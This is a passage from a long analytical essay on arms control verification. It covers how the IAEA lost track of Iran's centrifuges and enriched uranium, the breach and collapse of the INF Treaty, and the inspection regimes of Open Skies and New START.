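Supporters of the deal say that the American exit removed Iran's reason to comply. The deal's text supports their argument, because in it Iran stated that it would treat reimposed US sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran cited that paragraph in its May 2019 announcement. The timing also fits, since Iran kept to the limits for more than three years, including the year after the United States left, and first breached them after issuing an ultimatum about sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association read the early breaches as leverage, because Iran told inspectors about each one in advance and could still reverse them.

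Rouhani's ultimatum suggests that Iran waited a year to see whether the remaining parties would make up for the trade it had lost, so the delay doesn't necessarily contradict this account.

The US withdrawal in 2018 explains Iran's first breaches of the deal better than it explains enrichment to 60% purity. Iran began enriching to 60% in response to the explosion at Natanz, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA confirms Iran has started enriching uranium to 60% purity*. At the time, it was in talks with a new US administration that wanted to revive the deal. Iran seems very unlikely to have taken this step while the deal was working, but the withdrawal did not make it inevitable.

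The deal's limits would still have applied in June 2025, so their eventual expiry, which critics point to, doesn't explain what Iran had by then. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile ran until January 2031, and the shorter limit on centrifuges had seven months left. If Iran had still been complying, it would have had at most 202.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, and none enriched to 60%.

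The same argument is much stronger as a forecast. The Congressional Research Service notes that breakout time would have begun to shrink once the first limits expired in January 2026. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that the stockpile of new centrifuges would give Iran a "surge capacity" at that point. The deal's manufacturing limits, though, would have kept that stockpile to at most 800 machines without rotors. By comparison, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades in mid-2025, and about two thirds of them used advanced models. The Arms Control Association also expected further limits to hold total capacity steady until the deal's thirteenth year. A real weakness of the deal was that Iran could have built a large enrichment industry after 2031 without breaking it, but the US exit brought that danger forward by at least five years.

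Some critics point to the research that the deal allowed, which kept Iran's engineers in practice and may help explain how they had advanced centrifuges running in the main Natanz plant by November 2020. But the knowledge that most worried American officials came later. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, singles out the production of 60% uranium and the wider use of advanced centrifuges as sources of that knowledge. The deal prohibited both. Iran could ship the uranium abroad or dilute it, but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

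The claim that pressure needed more time is harder to test. Sanctions and enrichment rose together from 2019 until the end of Trump's first term, by which time Iran was enriching uranium to 20%. Nobody can rule out that a third or fourth year would have forced a better agreement, but the trend up to then gave little reason to expect it. The dispute over sanctions continued after Trump left office. According to Shafaq News' *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says* (2021), Washington and Tehran were still arguing in spring 2021 over who should move first, while Iran added centrifuges.

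The talks of 2021 and 2022 came closest to testing the supporters' view. If Iran had broken the limits only because it lost sanctions relief, the offer of renewed relief should have brought it back into compliance. The talks failed, partly because Iran demanded guarantees that a later US president would not leave the deal again. That demand was a result of the US exit in 2018, so the failure does not show that the exit was blameless, but it does show that restoring the deal was much harder than leaving it.

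The deal on offer had also lost some of its value. In February 2022, Iran International's *US Officials* reported that American officials expected a restored deal to give a breakout time of less than 12 months but still thought the deal worth reviving. A year later, Kahl told Congress that a return to the deal could constrain Iran but was unlikely.

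## Continuity of knowledge: what inspectors can no longer establish in Iran

Breakout estimates for Iran depended on what inspectors could count and measure. The IAEA lost the means to track Iran's total stock of centrifuges in 2022 and lost track of the uranium in June 2025. It describes both as a loss of continuity of knowledge, meaning the unbroken record of material and equipment that inspectors need to establish what exists and where it is.

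### How inspectors keep an unbroken record

The record for uranium starts with the operator of a plant, who lists the material it holds and reports whatever arrives or leaves. The IAEA adds and subtracts these changes to get what its safeguards glossary calls the book inventory, and inspectors then measure the actual material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships out 30. The book inventory is 110 kilograms, and if inspectors find only 108, then 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Small differences are normal, because some uranium sticks to pipes and no measurement is exact. If nobody can explain a difference, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing.

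Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last inspection, and a camera records people moving containers or running machines. In January 2022 Iran was moving production of centrifuge parts from a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, to one at Isfahan. The IAEA reported that its inspectors sealed every production machine at Karaj before they took down the cameras there, and two days later set up cameras in the new workshop. Because the seals went on first, nobody could restart the old machines without leaving a trace.

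Centrifuges are harder to track than uranium because they contain no nuclear material until they run. The IAEA therefore tracked rotor tubes and the bellows that join sections of tube, both of which are difficult to make. Under the nuclear deal, it continuously monitored the equipment that produced them. A full count of the rotors Iran had made, minus those that inspectors could see or knew to be broken, would give the number of centrifuges Iran might be hiding.

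Inspectors who return after a gap can count only the rotors that Iran shows them. If Iran declares that it made 3,000 while they were away and shows them 3,000, the numbers match even if it made 4,000. Inspectors could detect the extra 1,000 only from a record kept during production, which nobody can recreate afterwards.

### From February 2021 to the removal of the cameras

Until February 2021, inspectors worked in Iran under three sets of rules. A safeguards agreement under the NPT, in force since 1974, lets them check nuclear material at the plants Iran has declared. The Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally, let them visit other locations. The nuclear deal added access to places that hold no enriched uranium, such as the centrifuge workshops. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal, which left only the 1974 agreement.

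Cameras kept recording in the workshops, but the recordings stayed in Iran, and the IAEA could expect to see them only if the parties restored the deal. The recordings also soon had a gap. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a Washington group that analyses nuclear programmes, noted that the IAEA did not know what the Karaj workshop had made between June 2021 and January 2022, and so might be unable to establish whether Iran had diverted parts. The IAEA (2022) accepted that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotors and bellows, but it still expected the remaining recordings to show whether Iran's declarations were consistent with everything else it knew. That is a weaker check, but a false declaration would still have had to match the footage from all the other months.

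On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain undeclared uranium at three locations. Iran responded by disconnecting 27 cameras, according to the Arms Control Association. About 40 others stayed in place (Dawn's *Iran’s removal of cameras may deal ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear talks*), but the disconnected ones had covered centrifuge production and uranium mines. Grossi warned that Iran could now build centrifuges and send them to unknown places (The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*). He gave Iran three to four weeks to restore the equipment (World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). The deadline seems to have been a judgement about how much unrecorded production the IAEA could tolerate, since nothing physical changes after four weeks.

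In September 2022, the IAEA said that closing the gap in its knowledge would require Iran to hand over complete and accurate records (IAEA, 2022). The IAEA would also have to apply extra checks and establish whether its own cameras had recorded everything up to June. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges to the situation before February 2021. By September 2025, the IAEA no longer discussed conditions and stated that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

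For the next three years, inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, measured the uranium and counted the centrifuges installed there, but they had no way to rule out other centrifuges elsewhere.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material. Iran has never said what, if anything, it moved. On 2 July it enacted a law suspending cooperation, and in September the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium as well.

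Inspectors then regained some access. Iran agreed on procedures with the IAEA in Cairo in September 2025, but cancelled the agreement in November after another critical resolution from the agency's board. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not hit. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of them at least once since June. The thirteenth was a power station in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed plants.

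The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped work for the second time. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) described the agency's next assessment as containing no major changes. That is fair for the enriched uranium, which the IAEA already could not find, but the war also ended visits to undamaged sites. In February the IAEA could confirm that nobody had been separating plutonium at two Tehran facilities as of late December. In June it could no longer confirm this, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since the war began, inspectors have reported visits only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

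### The enrichment plant nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. In February 2026, Iran told them that the plant had been a target of the attacks but did not say whether it held any uranium.

The IAEA might have known about the plant much earlier if Iran had still been following a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped following this rule in February 2021 and went back to an older one, which requires the information only 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to make that change.

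In its confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the enrichment plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material, and that it was increasingly concerned (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnels at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached the same view. If so, the plant was close to some of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which Iran had stored in the same tunnels. Nobody has published evidence that the plant ever ran.

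Iran says it is refusing access because of the danger of further attack. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The danger is real, but it doesn't fully explain the refusal. In February the IAEA had offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design papers in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a bombed site. Nine months later the agency still did not know where the plant was, so Iran had presumably not shown it the papers.

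### What is known about the uranium

The figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and for that date it is unusually well supported. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the IAEA calculated the other 8, about a week's output, from Iran's information and the past performance of the plants.

| | What inspectors had verified by June 2025 | Estimates | Unknown today |
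|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 432.9 kg | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025; most of it still intact | Amount, chemical form and location |
| Centrifuges | More than 20,000 installed at three plants | Nearly 22,000 put out of action by the 2025 strikes | How many Iran has made since February 2021, and how many it keeps elsewhere |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Nothing | Inside the tunnel complex | Exact location, condition and contents |

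The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60% uranium survived, and diplomats have placed much of it in the Isfahan tunnels (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). In early February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance but could not show what the vehicles carried. The IAEA asked to inspect, without success. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calculates that the whole stock would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. According to Rauf, who once headed verification policy at the IAEA, the agency still has an inventory of the tagged cylinders from just before the strikes. If Iran presented the cylinders intact, inspectors could check them against it one by one.

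Some of the uranium may be elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and a complex under nearby Pickaxe Mountain as possible sites, and criticizes Grossi for telling interviewers more about the uranium's location than the IAEA tells its member states. Iranian officials have stated that enrichment has stopped (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Given the damage, it may well have, but the IAEA cannot verify that either. In mid-November 2026, Grossi said that the IAEA did not know where Iran's nuclear material was and that Tehran now tied the return of inspectors to a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

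### Iraq and the opposite mistake

Before 1991 Iraq hid a bomb programme from the IAEA. A decade later outsiders wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons.

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States led an invasion in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

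Part of the error came from gaps in Iraq's weapons records. Iraq had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not document the destruction. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, described an Iraqi air force document which suggested that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Those bombs would have held around 1,000 tonnes of agent. Blix warned the Security Council not to conclude that material existed just because it was unaccounted for, but many officials treated the discrepancy as a stockpile. They also had little new evidence to correct the mistake. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the United States had relied heavily on the UN inspectors and had no human sources of its own on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1998.

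The IAEA did better on the nuclear question, where it had already put together a largely coherent account before 1998. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that three months of renewed inspections had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme.

The loss of monitoring was not solely to blame for the Iraq war. Some intelligence sources had invented their claims, and the US government chose to invade while inspectors were at work and finding little. But four years without inspections made it easier to interpret each discrepancy in the worst way, and by the time inspectors returned, the belief that Iraq had banned weapons was already settled and harder for their findings to change.

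Iran differs from Iraq because inspectors had measured nearly all of its 60% uranium shortly before they lost access. Estimates of the current stockpile could still be too high, because some of the uranium may be buried beyond recovery or scattered in the rubble. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that Iran "maintains" 440.9 kilograms, but that figure was 17 months old and predated two bombing campaigns. Estimates of Iran's centrifuges could just as easily be too low, because nobody outside Iran knows how many it made after February 2021.

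### Whether strikes can replace verification

The argument for strikes is that inspectors can monitor centrifuges but cannot remove them, and that with breakout time below a week, even perfect inspections could no longer gain much time. The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts and a facility for producing uranium metal. No inspection regime could have done as much in 12 days. Supporters can add that monitoring was already poor, and that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its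 safeguards obligations on 12 June, the day before the attack.

The strikes did much less damage to the uranium. Sixteen cylinders are easier to move or bury than an enrichment plant. As of 12 June, inspectors had recently measured the contents of nearly all of them. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again, with the stated aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb, and still could not show where the uranium was. Further strikes would also need targets, and inspections had been one of the few reliable ways to learn what was at each site.

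Iran and Western governments disagree about who is responsible for the missing information. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there is no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites and that inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

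Each has a point about a different loss. Iran chose to end the centrifuge record three years before any bombs fell on its enrichment plants. The strikes interrupted the uranium record, and Iran's refusal has kept it broken. But Iran has grounds for caution. The February attack came two days after a round of talks with the United States that Grossi attended, and Washington has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran may fear that whatever it shows inspectors will become a target.

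If Iran reopened the bombed sites, inspectors would have to work among unexploded munitions and toxic uranium compounds, as Rauf points out, and the bombing may have dispersed some of the material. Recovering 90% of the uranium enriched to 60% would be a very good result, but the missing 44 kilograms would still contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's figure for one bomb. Inspectors might never establish whether that material was in the rubble or somewhere else.

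## Breach before exit: the INF Treaty and the return of its missiles

Iran told inspectors in advance each time it exceeded one of the nuclear deal's early limits. When a state breaches an agreement in secret, the other parties keep observing the limit until they discover the breach. The INF Treaty ended with both a breach and an exit. The United States withdrew in August 2019. By the American account, Russia had by then been breaking the ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres for about ten years, so the withdrawal cannot explain every such missile the two countries have deployed since.

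### What the inspectors checked

The negotiators designed the inspections around missiles that already existed in 1987. Each side had three years from June 1988 to destroy its missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. By May 1991 they had eliminated 2,692. The United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846, including 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each and could hit most NATO countries from Soviet territory. In the first 90 days, American teams carried out 115 inspections in the Soviet Union and the countries that hosted its missiles, according to International Information Programs, a US State Department office. The treaty allowed both sides to keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

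Inspectors also kept a permanent watch on one former missile plant in each country, a method called portal monitoring. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates at each plant, at Magna in Utah and Votkinsk in Russia, and checked the vehicles that came out. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, counted 1,391 inspections of all kinds between 1988 and 2001.

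Portal monitoring stopped at midnight on 31 May 2001, a deadline that followed from the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Either side could also raise complaints about compliance in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. The commission met in 2000 and then not again until November 2016, more than two years after the United States publicly accused Russia of cheating.

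### The case against the 9M729

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of the charge in a November 2018 press briefing, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. He said that Russia had secretly begun developing the 9M729 cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s, and had begun testing it later that decade.

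The treaty did not ban missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so either side could test them from a fixed launcher on land at any range. According to Coats, Russia flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each set of tests could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a missile that could reach banned distances from a mobile launcher.

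This helps explain why the United States took so long to accuse Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under-secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that Washington had known of the tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. US officials raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and made the charge public in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

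The charge rests on the claim that both sets of tests used the same missile, and the United States has never published its evidence for that claim. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but gave the public mostly context. A US compliance report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* cited Russia's secrecy, its earlier moves against the treaty and its failure to explain the tests. Allied governments received private briefings but were still slow to accept the charge. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general called a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment", and in December the alliance's foreign ministers endorsed the US finding without that qualification.

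Russia at first denied the accusation and complained that the United States had given no details. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its Russian designation in late 2017. It then described the 9M729 as an upgraded version of a permitted missile and said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign attachés the missile's canister and said that the 9M729 was longer than its predecessor because of its larger warhead and guidance system. Coats said that Russia had never answered questions about the flights from the fixed launcher. The changing story counts against Russia, and the US charge is probably true, but anyone without a security clearance has to take its central claim on trust.

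Russia made three charges of its own. It complained that the United States used banned types of missile as targets in missile defence tests, and that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington replied that the targets had never carried warheads and that drones, unlike missiles, return after their missions. The third charge, which was harder to answer, concerned a missile defence site that the United States opened in Romania in 2016. The site uses a version of the Mk-41, the launcher from which navy ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. US officials said the Romanian version lacked the software and fire-control equipment for Tomahawks. But the treaty did not require any visible difference between the two versions, so Russia could not confirm this from outside, and each government was asking the other to accept claims about the inside of a machine.

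### Whether inspectors could have settled it

In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, the under-secretary of state for arms control, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew.

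The objection was sound, though limited. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which depends on its weight, fuel load, and flight altitude and path. A display would also have come about ten years after the first tests, and Russia would have chosen the missile.

Inspectors at the test site in 2008 would only have needed to measure the missiles on the fixed and mobile launchers and see whether they matched, which would have been easier than calculating a range. Nobody could go back and do this in 2019, just as the IAEA cannot now count the centrifuge rotors that Iran made unobserved.

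Continuing the old inspections might not have been enough. Inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty designated. The plant they monitored at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s, while the 9M729 came from a different organisation, the Novator design bureau. According to the Arms Control Association, an American team stayed at Votkinsk after May 2001 under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. Nothing on the public record suggests that its presence helped with the 9M729. A permanent ban needs inspectors who can examine new missiles as they appear, but the INF Treaty's inspections were meant to verify the elimination of old ones. Once the old missiles were gone, any charge of cheating rested on one government's secret intelligence, which the other government could deny.

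States have settled such a charge without inspectors at least once. In 1983 the United States detected a large radar that the Soviet Union was building deep inside its own territory, although a 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. It halted construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began demolition in 1990. But satellites, which can show where a fixed radar station stands and which way it faces, cannot show how much fuel a cruise missile holds.

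### Leaving a treaty that the other side has broken

A state that stays in a treaty its rival is breaching observes a limit the rival ignores, and Coats believed Russia wanted the United States in that position. But if the state leaves, its rival can deploy openly. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned a House committee that Russia might welcome an American exit, and argued that Moscow alone should "pay the political and diplomatic price" of ending the treaty.

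At first, the Trump administration took a similar approach. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against those involved in making the 9M729, along with research on an American equivalent, and promised to drop both if Russia complied. In October 2018 President Trump instead announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty.

### The missiles since 2019

In March 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would test a ground-launched cruise missile, essentially a Tomahawk on a mobile launcher, in August. It did so on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended, and tested a ballistic missile in December. The army did not receive its first battery of Typhon, a mobile launcher that fires Tomahawks and the shorter-range SM-6, until December 2022. It had since formed a second battery and planned to field three more between fiscal years 2026 and 2028, according to the Congressional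 Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026). Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41, which shows that a land-based relative of the Romanian launchers can fire Tomahawks, though not that the Romanian launchers themselves could.

The United States has deployed its Typhon missile system mainly in the Pacific. The army took it to the northern Philippines in April 2024 and fired it in Australia in July 2025 (Army Recognition, *U.S. to deploy additional Typhon missile systems to Philippines in 2026*). It appeared in Japan that September, and China objected (Chavez, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*, 2025). On 5 May 2026 American troops fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon in the Philippines for the first time (Lee-Brago, *US fires missile during Balikatan*, 2026), and in June there were reports that the United States would place the system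 at a Japanese base (CNN Indonesia, *Jaga-jaga Ancaman Negara Ini, AS Pasang Sistem Rudal Typhon di Jepang*, 2026).

Few of the American missiles planned for Europe have been deployed there. In July 2024 Washington and Berlin agreed to station Tomahawks, SM-6s and hypersonic weapons in Germany (Judson (2024), *US to send Tomahawks, hypersonics, other long-range fires to Germany*), but by May 2026 the second Trump administration had effectively shelved the plan. Germany had also asked in July 2025 to buy Typhon launchers, and its defence ministry would not say whether Washington had replied, according to Höller (2026), *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*. In September 2026 the two governments signed an agreement to expand production of American strike missiles in Germany (Sprenger (2026), *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot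 interceptors, strike missiles*). European countries are also developing their own long-range missiles, most of them due from 2027, according to YAC News (2026), *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked*.

Russia had four battalions of the 9M729 by 2019 and may have formed a fifth since, according to Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. When the treaty ended, Putin declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also proposed mutual inspections of Kaliningrad and of the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. Washington was willing to discuss transparency measures but withdrew from the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

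In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, according to *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025). Putin announced on 1 August 2025 that mass production had begun. Three days later Russia's foreign ministry declared the moratorium over, saying the United States had been moving launchers into Europe and the Asia-Pacific for exercises since 2023 (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*).

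By the end of that year, Russia had put the Oreshnik on combat alert, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Lewis and two colleagues had by then used satellite images to identify its likely base, a disused airfield in Belarus. In September 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that units of an Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Terajima (2026), in *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). By then Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine three times (Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). Photographs of debris confirmed in early 2026 that Russia has also used the 9M729 against Ukraine.

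### Breach, exit or China

Of the usual explanations, only the Russian breach accounts for the 9M729, because the missile was in service more than two years before the United States left the treaty. The breach also gave Washington a reason to leave, which some officials had wanted. John Bolton had argued that the United States should treat it as an opportunity to quit the INF Treaty. He had also welcomed the intelligence on North Korean enrichment as a "hammer" against the Agreed Framework. In October 2018, as national security adviser, he took the news of the withdrawal to Moscow. The breach does not explain why an American response to a missile aimed mainly at Europe ended up in the Philippines and Japan.

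The American exit explains Typhon, which the United States could not lawfully have tested with a Tomahawk under the treaty. The exit played a smaller part in the Oreshnik. The US government believes that Russia based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, a missile it tested four times between 2011 and 2013. The treaty classed a ballistic missile by its longest test range, and one of those flights covered about 5,800 kilometres, so Russia could call the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, exempt from the ban. That argument would have been weaker for the Oreshnik, because American officials had maintained in 1988 that a missile tested at long range with one payload and at shorter range with another could still count as banned. After the treaty ended in 2019, Russia no longer needed the argument, which made the Oreshnik easier to build. But Russia first used the missile more than five years later, nearly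 three years into a full-scale war, and the war seems the likelier reason for the timing. The moratorium's end explains even less, because Russia was already mass-producing the missile by then.

China never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned. Trump cited this in 2018, and it explains why the United States has sent Typhon launchers to the Philippines. Gomez (2026), in *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*, reported that more would follow despite Beijing's protests. Critics of the withdrawal replied that American ships and aircraft could already reach targets in China without breaking the treaty. Its supporters answered that air bases in the region were vulnerable and that the navy's ships were needed for other missions. China's freedom to build these missiles does not explain the Oreshnik in Belarus, and for three decades it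 had not driven either party out of the treaty. It probably made the treaty less valuable to both, so that neither worked as hard to save it.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out Washington in 2005 about leaving the treaty, and told the US defence secretary in 2007 that Russia wanted the banned missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Later that year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States backed the idea, but no other country signed up. The original ban was possible because each side had missiles to trade. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap its SS-20s only after American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983. By 2007 the two countries had, at least officially, destroyed all their missiles of this class, so they had none to offer China in exchange for its own.

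## Unequal loss of information: Open Skies and New START

Once the INF Treaty had ended, both sides could legally build the missiles it had banned. With the end of New START and the departures from Open Skies, governments have so far lost mainly information. Open Skies did not limit weapons, and neither side had visibly exceeded New START's limits in the weeks after it expired. Some governments lost less than others, because those with their own spy satellites, or with a rival that debates its forces in public, can replace much of the information a treaty gave them.

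### An Open Skies flight

Each member of the Treaty on Open Skies accepted a yearly quota of flights over its territory, scaled roughly to its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus combined, 12 each for Germany, France and Britain, and two for Portugal. No state could fly more missions than it had to accept.

The observing state normally used its own aircraft, though the host could insist on supplying one. Officers from the host country checked the sensors beforehand and flew on board. The treaty allowed cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, and limited the resolution of each. The equipment also had to be on sale to every member, so small countries could use sensors as good as those of large ones.

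Both governments kept the same images, which made it hard for either to claim that the other had faked them. Members could also share them freely, whereas governments are often reluctant to release satellite pictures that reveal what their satellites can do. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States flew a special mission over Ukraine with observers from several allies on board. The United States learned little that its satellites could not have shown it, and the flight was mostly a public show of support for Ukraine.

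### Who needed the flights

When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, it cited Russian restrictions on flights. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, after complaining that a long Polish flight in 2014 had disrupted civil aviation. It also refused flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty bars flights that close to a non-member's border, and Russia regards the two regions as independent states, while nearly every other government regards them as part of Georgia. In September 2019 Russia refused a flight over a large military exercise. American officials also said Russia was using its own flights to photograph infrastructure it might attack.

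The restrictions were real, and the one on the exercise undermined the treaty's purpose of letting neighbours see troops gathering. But they covered a small part of Russia, and Washington had already retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. The complaint about infrastructure was weaker because the host learned the route in advance, and commercial satellites could photograph the same sites in similar detail without its consent. The United States had also flown over Russia almost three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

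The loss of Open Skies flights was small for Washington. But most of its European allies had no reconnaissance satellites, and the flights gave them pictures of Russia that did not depend on what the United States chose to share. The allies kept the right to fly over Russia after the American exit, but only for a year. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to Washington and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021.

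In May 2021 the new Biden administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty, and by early June the US Air Force had flown both of its Open Skies aircraft to a storage yard in the Arizona desert.

Russia's exit from Open Skies took effect while its army was massing around Ukraine. The flights would probably have added little warning of the invasion. Newspapers were already publishing commercial satellite pictures of the build-up, and several European governments doubted whether Putin meant to use the troops, an intention that aerial photographs could not have revealed. The loss of the flights probably mattered more for independence. A country that relies on another government's satellites, or on companies which that government regulates, can lose access to images at short notice. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial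 satellite images supplied through an American government programme.

### What New START let each side see

New START gave both parties much finer detail than any photograph could. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Inspectors chose one missile, and the host removed enough of its covering for them to count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry a single warhead. The host could drape the cones to protect their design as long as the number stayed visible. The other eight inspections were for sites that held only non-deployed missiles and launchers.

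The count was useful because each side had already declared how many warheads every deployed missile carried. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and American inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile on each of their ten yearly base visits. Each visit would have a 90% chance of missing the cheating, and all ten would miss it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The inspectors would therefore have a 65% chance of catching it within a year and an 88% chance within two. They would usually miss cheating on one missile in a hundred, but that would add only a few warheads.

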